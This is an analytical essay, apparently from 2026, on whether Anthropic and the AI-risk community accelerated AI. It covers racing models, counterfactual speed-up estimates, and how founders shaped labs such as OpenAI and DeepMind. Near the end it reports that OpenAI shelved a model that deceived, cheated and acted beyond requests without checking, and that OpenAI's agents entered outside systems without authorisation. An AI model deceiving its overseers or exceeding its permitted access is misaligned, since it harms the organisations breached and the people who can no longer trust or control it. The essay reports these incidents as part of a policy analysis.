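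A broader group of critics signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 18 November 2026. They accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. Anthropic sold shares to the public the next day, raising more than $81 billion, and the statement had over 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Hendrycks is not a neutral source, because he runs the Center for AI Safety.

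The signatories include campaigners who want to halt AI development and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Some, such as the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have worked for competitors. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved without agreeing on what would have happened without the company. The text they signed does not address that question, and an unsafe company can still be safer than whatever would have replaced it.

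### How an extra competitor affects care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the worry that extra competitors make a race more dangerous. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precautions between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus precautions builds powerful AI first. Its level of precautions is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team with precautions of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

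A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses:

Precautions = μ ÷ (e × number of teams), up to a maximum of 1

A team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so carelessness hurts it less on average, but cutting precautions still improves its chances of winning by just as much. If μ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams take full precautions and there is no risk of disaster, while three teams choose a precaution level of 0.67, which gives a 33% chance of disaster.

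An extra team can make the race safer if each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. If capability matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 4, with e still 0.5), going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 4.7% to 3.1%. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead, and extra teams always add risk because they tend to shrink that lead.

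Some of the assumptions fit AI well, because there are few leading labs, careful testing takes time, and OpenAI's founders were openly afraid of Hassabis winning. Others fit badly, because several companies can succeed at once, revise their precautions as they go, and adopt one another's safety methods.

The assumption that matters most here is that every team has the same enmity. Anthropic's founders would say that they care more about safety than about who wins. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out that case, but one can solve their model again with a careful newcomer whose enmity is zero. With μ = 1, e = 0.5 for the ordinary teams and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster is:

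| Ordinary teams already racing | Nobody joins | A careful team joins | Another ordinary team joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 12% | 33% |
| Three | 33% | 35% | 50% |

The careful newcomer adds some risk in both rows because the ordinary teams respond by taking fewer precautions, but it is still much better than another ordinary team. So in this model, whether Anthropic made the race safer or more dangerous depends on whether it took the place of a less careful company. When three ordinary teams are already racing, even the careful newcomer cuts its precautions to 0.83, because beating more dangerous rivals is worth some extra risk. Critics distrust similar reasoning from Anthropic.

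There is little sign that Anthropic kept anyone else out of the race. Musk founded xAI two years later, and Chinese companies joined too. If Anthropic simply added a competitor, its own caution was probably not enough to make the race safer, and the case for founding it depends on effects the model leaves out, mainly Anthropic's research and its influence on rivals and governments. The case is stronger if Anthropic's staff and money would otherwise have gone to a less careful lab.

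Newer work also suggests that extra competitors are dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. With three labs, the final stage of development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. With two, it takes about 28 months and the chance is 53%. Gan took the three-lab figures from another group's scenario, so they are not forecasts. The model also treats all labs as alike.

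There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind a rival chose the unsafe option more often. The race was short and artificial, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but the result matches what OpenAI did when it feared that Anthropic would launch first.

### Promises kept and changed

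Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is the best evidence that it gave something up for safety. An ordinary start-up with the same model might have released it that summer and begun the chatbot boom several months before ChatGPT did. But Anthropic's existence still made the boom start three to four months earlier than it otherwise would have, because a rumour about the company hurried Altman into releasing ChatGPT.

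Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, is the clearest case of rivals following the company's example. In it, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI and DeepMind soon published policies of their own, after organisers of a British summit on AI safety asked the leading companies for them. Anthropic had been lobbying the British and American governments for such policies, and even its critics give it some credit for its rivals' policies. Some risk specialists thought the policy a poor example, because it left out standard parts of risk management and let each company judge its own models.

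Anthropic's promises also changed. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of danger before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its third-level safeguards without having publicly defined the fourth, and a spokesperson said that a 2024 revision had replaced the earlier promise. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) cites the Center for AI Safety as saying that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Gan's model gives some support to that decision, since one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. But a promise that required sacrifice was the best reason to believe that Anthropic would behave differently from its rivals under pressure, so dropping it makes the fifth premise harder to believe.

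Anthropic's record on legislation is mixed too. In 2024 it opposed the first version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, partly because the state could have sued companies before any harm occurred. After the bill was amended, Anthropic cautiously supported it. Some of the bill's backers valued that support highly, but the governor vetoed the bill.

### The proposals to slow down

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slowing AI progress in three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, then companies in democracies would agree on limits, and finally governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling later ones. That is a reasonable point about research, but it also excuses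 the years Anthropic spent catching up.

Amodei was not the only person pushing for a slowdown. Days before his proposal, a researcher named Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, and his post about it went viral (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #81*). Altman and Musk both welcomed Amodei's proposal. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader can gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. But a call to slow down from a company in last place would have carried less weight, which is some evidence for the founders' view that influence requires being near the front.

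Anthropic's first steps were small. In November it promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short and supposes that the most dangerous stretch might take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

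In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years and an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate.

The evaluators' access may matter more than the 14 days. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can race or hold back, and find that holding back is harder to sustain when each can hide its latest capabilities from the other. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, while calling on governments to require them of other leading companies. On 29 September it also signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets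 no limit on speed, so each lab still gains as much as before by going faster.

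## Estimates of how far people worried about AI risk sped it up

Other people besides Anthropic's founders feared powerful AI and also helped to build it. They introduced DeepMind's founders to their first large investor, paid for part of OpenAI's early research and worked on GPT-3. The largest claims about counterfactual impact in AI are about all of these people together, including estimates that they sped AI up by five years or more.

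### Why one removal at a time can miss the effect

Without early funding from Peter Thiel's firm, DeepMind would still have had perhaps a two in three chance of starting, because Jaan Tallinn or Dustin Moskovitz might have funded it instead. But both men were among the people worried about AI risk, so an estimate of what would have happened without that whole group has to exclude them too.

If a laboratory needs one backer, and three people would each independently pay with a probability of one half, the chance that at least one of them pays is 87.5%. Removing any one person lowers it by 12.5 percentage points, to 75%, and removing all three lowers it to zero. Their separate impacts add up to 37.5 points, less than half of their joint impact of 87.5 points.

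Paul Christiano's guess that his work sped up AI by a few days has the same limitation, because the colleagues who might have replaced him also cared about safety. His estimate could be right for him alone even if people worried about safety sped it up far more as a group.

### Who belongs to the circle

People worried about AI risk gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI and later became the best-known person warning against it. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) credits him with strongly influencing Thiel's early AI investments and inspiring one of DeepMind's co-founders. Altman has called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. That is generous, and emails from 2015 show that Altman was also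 thinking about Google. Hagey adds that Thiel's complaints about slow technological progress had already pushed Altman towards ambitious engineering projects, including AI.

Two overlapping movements formed around these ideas. The rationality community, which met on the forum LessWrong, tries to reason more accurately. Effective altruism (EA) tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The circle also includes donors such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, and researchers such as Christiano and Amodei.

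Any estimate depends on who counts as part of the circle of people worried about AI risk. If Musk was a member, a history without the circle also lacks a large share of OpenAI's early money. If he was only an acquaintance, he might have come to fear AI without the circle's influence.

In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026), the blogger henryaj made the case that people worried about AI risk had sped it up a lot, and listed their contributions. Christiano and Amodei helped invent RLHF, a small group of effective altruists worked out the scaling laws, and Amodei pressed OpenAI to use a whole supercomputer for one model. Henryaj doubts that anyone else wanted to put millions of dollars into training language models, but admits that all this might have happened anyway. That doubt goes too far, because Baidu and MIT had similar scaling laws and Google had already trained its chatbot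 Meena at great expense.

### The numbers people have given

Most of the estimates come from online discussions in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. The best known discussion began when Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace closed an office they ran in Berkeley, California, for people working on AI risk and related causes. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023) reproduces the messages in which they explained the decision. Habryka wrote that this community had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and seemed to have had a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines".

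A reader asked whether "quite large" meant a speed-up of 6 to 48 months or of more than a decade. Habryka answered that an average of a decade seemed extreme, and put the chance of a speed-up of more than ten years at 3%. Another LessWrong maintainer was surprised, having thought people believed the speed-up was 10 to 40 years.

| Estimate by | What is removed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| The reader who questioned Habryka, 2023 | The circle's influence on AI companies | Less than 4 years to AGI |
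| A second reader, 2023 | The same | About 5 years on average |
| Habryka, 2023 | Actions by people close to the rationality community | 3% chance of more than 10 years |
| A defender of Open Philanthropy's grant, 2023 | Staff with EA motives at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years |
| A critic of OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI's bets on GPT-3 and RLHF | 3 to 7 years to something like ChatGPT |
| A critic of Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, over about nine months | 3 to 5 months |
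| A sceptic about the circle's importance, 2025 | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | 6 months to 1 year by 2025 |

These figures measure different things. Some are for the effect of a movement, and others are for the effect of a single company. Some concern the date of AGI, which nobody knows, while the critic of OpenAI was estimating when a chatbot would have arrived. Adding the figures up would also count some people twice, since many of Anthropic's founders were among the OpenAI staff who worried about AI risk.

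The estimate for OpenAI's staff is the easiest to compare with other evidence. If OpenAI had never existed, a model like GPT-3 would probably have arrived one to three years later. If the worried staff alone sped up AI by three years, they would account for nearly all of OpenAI's effect. That is hard to believe, because Alec Radford, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman were also advancing the work. The person who made the estimate said it was higher than most people's.

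One participant in these discussions agreed that the circle had founded Anthropic but wanted more evidence about OpenAI, arguing that showing that the main people had talked at EA events is very different from showing that OpenAI would not exist without EA.

### How the low and high figures arise

The reader who estimated less than four years gave the fullest argument. This reader argued that the circle helped to start companies that aimed for AGI instead of small commercial improvements. Their ambition made it respectable to spend millions of dollars on training a general model, and that spending increased the demand for better chips and algorithms. This could have started serious work on AGI up to ten years early. But without the circle, video games would still have paid for powerful graphics chips, and as computing became cheaper, more people could have tried large models until one of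 them persuaded investors. Progress would then have been faster because it started later.

The second reader gave no reasons for the figure of five years, only adding that he or she was very angry about what had happened. One can still work out what such a figure requires. Assume, as before, that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year and the largest training runs grow fourfold. A field that starts late with the same budget can buy more computation, and each year of lateness then gives back about 0.29 years:

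Remaining delay = late start × (1 − log 1.5 ÷ log 4)

Starting seven years late delays AGI by about five years, and starting ten years late delays it by about seven. Cheap chips alone therefore cannot reduce the delay from a ten-year late start to four years, so the late starters would also have to scale up faster. If getting from AlexNet to AGI takes 15 years at fourfold annual growth, followers who began ten years later would need growth of about 6.4-fold a year to finish four years behind.

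The low figure thus allows for a longer head start than the high one needs, yet ends with a shorter delay. The two differ mainly over how quickly people would have spent money once they noticed that large models worked. Spending rose very fast after ChatGPT, which supports the low figure, but by then investors had seen a decade of impressive results, many from laboratories that the circle had helped to start.

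#### Whether anyone else would have aimed at AGI

The highest estimates assume that almost nobody else would have tried to build AGI. After language models became popular, one writer argued that if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all shut down, businesses might take a few decades longer to reach AGI. The founders had chosen this goal when the subject was embarrassing and investors had little interest in it. According to the writer, no other large organisation had a serious plan for reaching AGI, so companies would have kept making language models bigger without aiming at anything more.

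That description was plausible in 2012 but doesn't fit the years since ChatGPT well, because Musk has started xAI and Chinese companies have come within months of the leaders. Closing the three laboratories now would also have a very different effect from never having founded them, because their methods and former employees would remain.

The opposing argument in the Lightcone discussion was that Sutskever, Alex Graves, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Demis Hassabis would have worked on AI without LessWrong. This is strong evidence that deep learning would have developed anyway, but weaker evidence that well-funded AGI laboratories would have. Hassabis wanted to build one but struggled to find investors. Even Vicarious had Moskovitz on its board, although rich people outside the LessWrong circle also invested in it.

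In October 2022, Habryka noticed that people worried about AGI were responsible for a large share of the progress towards it. He suspected that thinking about AGI all day made them better at building it. Another explanation he considered was that the community attracted clever people who were open to strange ideas. If that is right, many of them would have gone into AI anyway once it became exciting, and the community's effect was smaller than its members' achievements suggest.

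#### Whether computing power or ideas set the pace

The critic who credited OpenAI with a speedup of three to seven years described two extreme cases. In the first, AGI arrives as soon as computing power is cheap enough, regardless of what anyone discovers, so OpenAI would have brought GPT-3 forward without changing the date of AGI. In the second, AGI requires a series of ideas and experiments that each depend on the one before, so taking one step three years early could bring AGI three years closer.

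The critic thought the real world was nearer to the second. Research on recent language models points more towards the first, since computing power explains most of the difference between the models. But somebody still had to decide to buy that computing power, and the experiments that justified buying more were expensive. Habryka allowed for both. He did not think AGI was bound to arrive soon, but he expected that within a decade computing would become cheap enough for someone to try the same things. On the same 1.5-fold trend, the cost of GPT-3's final training run would have fallen from $12 million to about $210,000 in ten years, which many universities could afford. A delay of much more than ten years would therefore have been unlikely unless chips had stopped improving.

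#### Whether a lost year was a useful year

People who worry about AI often say that a company that speeds it up "burns timeline", meaning that it uses up the years left for learning to control AI. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* illustrates this with forecasts from the website Metaculus. In about a year, the expected date of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, moved from 2043 to 2031. Forecasters also change their dates when they learn that AI was closer than they had thought, so the change does not show that AI sped up by 12 years. Astral Codex Ten also suspected that the forecasters had overreacted.

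One reply to the critic of OpenAI was that alignment researchers had lost little. Much of their work before large language models rested on wrong guesses about what AI would be like, so more years of it might have been wasted. On this view, the important period is between the first capable language models and AGI. If both would have come three years later without OpenAI, researchers would have had just as much useful time. The critic thought this was roughly true, because impressive language models attract the money that leads to AGI.

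### A history in which nobody worried

A fictional scenario on LessWrong describes how AI might have developed without the circle. In it, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman, and nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. AlexNet still wins its contest and Google still invents the transformer, but companies invest more slowly and use reinforcement learning for traffic and advertising instead of Go. In 2021 cloud companies begin selling crude language models as office software, and nobody calls them general or trains them on human preferences.

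In the scenario, hobbyists are the first to find that much larger models work better, and big companies quietly copy them. A telephone company's customer service program learns to close complaints by telling people that an engineer has already visited. Companies respond to such failures by adding monitoring screens. Models reach the computing scale of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, in 2025 and the size of GPT-4 in 2026, about three years later than in reality. Then cheap chips and large profits speed up progress. By 2028 the technology has almost caught up with a well-known forecast in which AI takes over AI research in 2027, and people begin to worry when it is probably too late.

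The scenario's author says that it is a story, not evidence. The author wrote it to challenge the assumption that a world without the circle would have had more time to make AI safe, arguing that nobody in that world would have been using the time. The story does show how a three-year delay could shrink to about one year. But the late starters catch up partly because the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, licenses its technology to other firms during the pandemic, which removes a bottleneck in chip production. Nothing about Yudkowsky's absence makes that likely. If ASML kept its monopoly, as it did in reality, the late starters would probably catch up more slowly.

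The sceptic in the table thought the scenario exaggerated the circle's importance. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, the computer Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would match people. Yudkowsky connected founders with funders, but others were looking for the same opportunities. On this view, the circle slightly sped up something that was going to happen anyway.

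The author answered that people were treating technology as predetermined. In the author's view, Microsoft and Facebook might not have cared about language models if they had been leading the field, just as companies neglected solar power for decades although it was available. The solar comparison is only partly convincing, because solar panels had few other customers to bring down their price, whereas gamers were paying for better graphics chips regardless of what happened in AI.

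The sceptic's estimate of six months to a year still looks too short. Without the circle, OpenAI would very likely not have existed in the same form, and DeepMind would have been weaker or would not have existed. Cheaper chips and eager investors would have made up for part of the delay. AI in 2026 would most plausibly have been one to three years behind, with a small chance of a much longer delay.

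### Estimators who know the people

Nearly everyone who gave a number was judging friends, rivals or their own past work. Habryka had spent almost a decade building up the community and lost much of his trust in it, partly because of the collapse of FTX. He admitted some of his complaints might be excuses for disliking how professional it had become. The maintainer who had expected a figure of 10 to 40 years said five more years before AGI would not be worth losing LessWrong's whole history, because without it hardly anyone would have been able to think clearly about the danger.

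Such feelings can bias an estimate in either direction. In *evalu's shortform*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, evalu argued that the early figures had done great good by tying AI safety to careful reasoning. One reply warned that members of many subcultures think this well of themselves, so people should discount such judgements about their own. Another answered that most groups with a stated purpose do advance it, and that each case has to be examined in detail. The warning applies to guilt as well as pride, because believing that one's friends brought AGI five years closer also implies that they are very important.

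Outsiders have done little to check these estimates. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) called the movements' influence "truly remarkable" and congratulated them on it, whereas Habryka had regretted it. But the post responded to Habryka's claim, so its agreement is not independent evidence.

Nobody has tested any of these estimates, and most came with no calculation. The best available check would be to look at Google's internal plans from 2018 to 2020. If its managers were considering a large general language model before they heard of GPT-3, the lower figures would be much more credible.

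## Whether founders shaped how AI developed more than when

If nobody in the field had worried about AI's dangers, AI might have arrived only a few years later, but different people would have owned it and decided what to do with it. Founders may therefore matter more for how AI develops than for when. Competition limits a founder's effect on timing because rivals that want to sell the same product will soon build it, but they have much less reason to copy the founder's ownership structure, safety rules or favourite research projects.

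Google's recent troubles show how little one lab can change when AI advances. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites DeepMind engineers who said that from mid-2025 Google had concentrated on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while rivals moved ahead on models that write code. Google's next large model then missed three release dates. By August 2026, its best released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese companies on an independent index. The mistake delayed Google by months but did little to slow the field, because everyone else kept going.

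The claim that founders shaped how AI developed more than when would be doubtful if labs with different founders behaved alike, or if country and market position better explained their differences. It would also be doubtful if labs abandoned their founders' choices while the founders were still there. Effects on timing and effects on character can't be measured in the same unit, but a fair way to compare them is by how long each lasted. A two-year head start can shrink as followers catch up, and a founder's rules can also weaken over time.

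### Seven labs with similar abilities

Since 2024, each lab in the table has at some point come within about half a year of the best models. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin, a former academic researcher, founded Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models.

Most of the information comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which does not cover Moonshot. A safety framework is a company's published plan for finding and handling dangerous abilities in its models. A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The last column shows the number of research papers on extreme risks from 2023 to May 2026.

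| Lab | Public weights | Safety framework | Ownership and control | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Smaller models only | Yes | Part of Google | 40 |
| OpenAI | Smaller models only | Yes | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | 28 |
| Anthropic | None | Yes | Public benefit corporation; a trust can choose most directors | 46 |
| Meta | Llama models | Yes | Ordinary company under Mark Zuckerberg | 9 |
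| xAI | Older models only | Yes | Part of Musk's SpaceX | 0 |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | Ordinary company | 0 |
| Moonshot | Yes | Not covered | Ordinary company | Not covered |

The institute also grades the companies, but it campaigns for stricter control of AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns. The traits in the table depend less on the reviewers' opinions than the grades do, although a count of papers doesn't account for the quality of the papers or the size of the lab.

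A company's market position and country seem to explain its decision to release model weights better than its founders do. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and the French company Mistral have different founders, but all four release weights and have no published safety framework. A company behind the leaders can win users by giving its models away, and it has less to lose by doing so than a leader does. Principle may also matter. Mistral told Axios that open models are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else".

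All five American-owned labs have safety frameworks, partly because of the law. The Future of Life Institute reports that the labs published fuller versions as American and European compliance deadlines approached. A founder who disliked such documents would probably have had to publish one anyway.

The research papers are better evidence for the founders' influence. Google, which owns DeepMind, and Meta are both large advertising companies that could afford extensive safety research, yet DeepMind published more than four times as many safety papers as Meta. Legg, a DeepMind cofounder, had worked on safety since the company's early days, so the founders plausibly caused part of this difference. In 2023 DeepMind published 13 safety papers, more than Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

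However, a founder's stated worries about AI may not predict how careful the lab will be. Musk has been warning about AI since before he helped to start OpenAI, but the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and quietly gave up that status 13 months later. This counts against the idea that worried founders build careful labs, but is more consistent with the broader thesis that founders shaped how AI developed, because Musk controlled xAI and could have chosen otherwise.

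Anthropic and OpenAI make the closest comparison because Anthropic grew out of OpenAI. Their clearest difference concerns military work, where Anthropic's leaders gave up an important customer to keep limits that their rivals did not insist on. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products, according to Nolan. OpenAI, Google and xAI signed agreements for classified use, and Google's allowed any lawful government purpose.

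Even so, the restrictions were narrower than they might sound. The Future of Life Institute says Amodei was asked about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but maintained that the use had not broken the company's rules because a human made the final decision.

The refusal also left the Pentagon with several other suppliers. At least when a founder withholds something, the availability of alternatives therefore limits the founder's effect on how AI develops as well as when. Releasing something is different because one lab can make it available to everyone, and nobody can take it back. If each of seven labs independently had a 90% chance of keeping a dangerous model's weights private, there would be only a 48% chance that all seven did.

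### OpenAI's changes of structure

OpenAI's founders made it a nonprofit partly so that the need to make money would not decide how they used AGI. In its charter, OpenAI also promised that, late in the development of AGI, it would stop competing with a careful rival that shared its values and start helping that rival.

The cost of computing soon put the nonprofit under pressure. Musk told his co-founders in a 2018 email that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it" (quoted in O'Brien 2026, *Could anything but profit steer AI?*). The capped-profit company of 2019 was a compromise. Returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board stayed in control.

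The board used that control on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them also stood to profit from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis put at risk. Sutskever, one of the four directors, changed sides, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal with a mostly new board.

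The directors had the legal power to replace Altman, but they could not stop the staff from rebuilding the company elsewhere. If everyone who threatened to leave had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with about 70 employees. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's money and computers. The nonprofit structure was therefore much weaker in practice than on paper. Altman was very hard to remove, but because the employees owned shares, it is difficult to tell how much of their support was personal loyalty.

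In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free the company from the nonprofit's control and give the nonprofit shares in return. Critics wrote an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan, and the following May the nonprofit's chairman announced that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation and received a stake in it worth about $130 billion at the time. The foundation plans to spend $25 billion, initially on curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. Its safety committee still oversees the whole company.

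By May 2026 OpenAI was an $852 billion business preparing to sell shares to the public, far from the nonprofit its founders announced in 2015. But if they had started an ordinary company, no charity would have held a $130 billion stake in it, and the attorneys general would have had much less power to object. The founders' choice still had large effects ten years later, though mostly not the ones they had described. After what happened in 2023, it is doubtful that the foundation could overrule the company in a serious dispute.

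Not every change came from outside pressure. OpenAI now keeps its best models private, much as Sutskever recommended in January 2016, although it had described a different plan to the public.

### DeepMind's attempts to leave Google

Google at first let DeepMind stay in London and, as Knowles puts it, let Hassabis pursue "more or less whatever he liked". This freedom depended on Google's goodwill, so the founders looked for something more secure. Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards making DeepMind independent again. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), citing Mallaby's biography, reports that lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let the lab go, but Google never did.

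Hoffman's money would have run out in less than three years at the rate of DeepMind's 2017 loss, about $360 million. An independent DeepMind would soon have needed another rich partner, much as OpenAI needed Microsoft, and that partner would have had its own demands.

Google used its control more after ChatGPT appeared. Knowles describes how Sundar Pichai made DeepMind concentrate on a large language model, although Hassabis would have preferred to work on problems such as disease and climate change. In 2018, after protests over a military contract, Google had publicly promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against the 2026 Pentagon agreement, and some London staff began trying to form a union.

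When Hassabis stepped back that August, his successor did not get the title of chief executive and now reports directly to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that this moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California. Google denied this and promised that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

Some of what Hassabis wanted survived. He still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, and has become Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). AlphaFold's predictions remain free for anyone to use. His influence lasted longest in science, where his work did not compete with Google's main products. Selling the company in 2014 probably shaped DeepMind's character more than anything its founders tried later.

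### Pressure from rivals

Other labs have changed in similar ways. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to stop developing a model if it came close to a dangerous threshold. Between 2024 and 2026, all four also reversed earlier bans on military use. The labs have different founders, so these changes probably have a common cause. Competition is the obvious one, though for military work the government's demand for AI also matters.

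OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* reserves the right to adjust the company's safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, and then announce the adjustment publicly. This clause does not contradict the original charter, which dealt with a careful rival rather than a careless one. But a careless rival is the more likely problem, and the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards.

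OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence against the view that competition always overrides caution. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had been due in October and that people expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

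The decision was a smaller sacrifice than it might appear, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two related models that same month. It also followed a summer in which OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of other organisations. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability as its two reasons for stronger safeguards. TechSpot points out that OpenAI announced the slowdown just over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down.

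The pressure had grown by September. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and it paused training of its most advanced models. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that OpenAI confirmed the GPT-6.1 decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A company in that position had good reasons to hold back a deceptive model, whatever its founders believed.

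Altman's record makes it hard to credit the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 to a founder's character. He hurried out ChatGPT in November 2022 despite doubts about its quality, but in 2026 the company he still ran held back a much stronger model. The main differences were that the dangers were greater and more public, and that other leading labs were also calling for a slowdown. The decision is good evidence that labs do not always give in to competition, but it is weak evidence of founders' influence.

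The safeguards may also outlast the pressure that produced them. In July the Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for completing outside tests only after a period of wide use inside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described protections at every stage, including alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use. A better test will come when OpenAI is losing to a less careful rival without scrutiny from senators.

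### Founders or their staff

A lab's character may come from its employees as much as from its founders. Founders choose whom to hire, but researchers also choose where to work. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* lists what the most sought-after researchers consider: money, computing power, a lab's chance of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use their power responsibly. One or two important hires can attract more. A small early difference between two labs can grow this way, as cautious people join the more cautious lab and make it even more cautious.

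Some departures from DeepMind fit this pattern. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on its safety team, resigned over the Pentagon agreement after months of trying to change the company's mind. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic, as did two other AlphaFold researchers. But employees told Nolan that many people were moving to labs that had not yet gone public, hoping to get rich when they did, so people do not always move to Anthropic because of its values.

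The sorting of like-minded researchers into the same lab makes comparisons between labs exaggerate how much founders changed the industry as a whole. Suppose that without Anthropic, its researchers would have written 30 of their 46 safety papers at OpenAI, Google or a university. Anthropic's counterfactual impact would then be 16 papers, and without it the other labs would look more careful than they do now. But gathering in one company gave these researchers control of a leading lab, which they would not have had as a minority elsewhere. It is hard to imagine them refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of their models, as Anthropic did, if they had been scattered across three companies.

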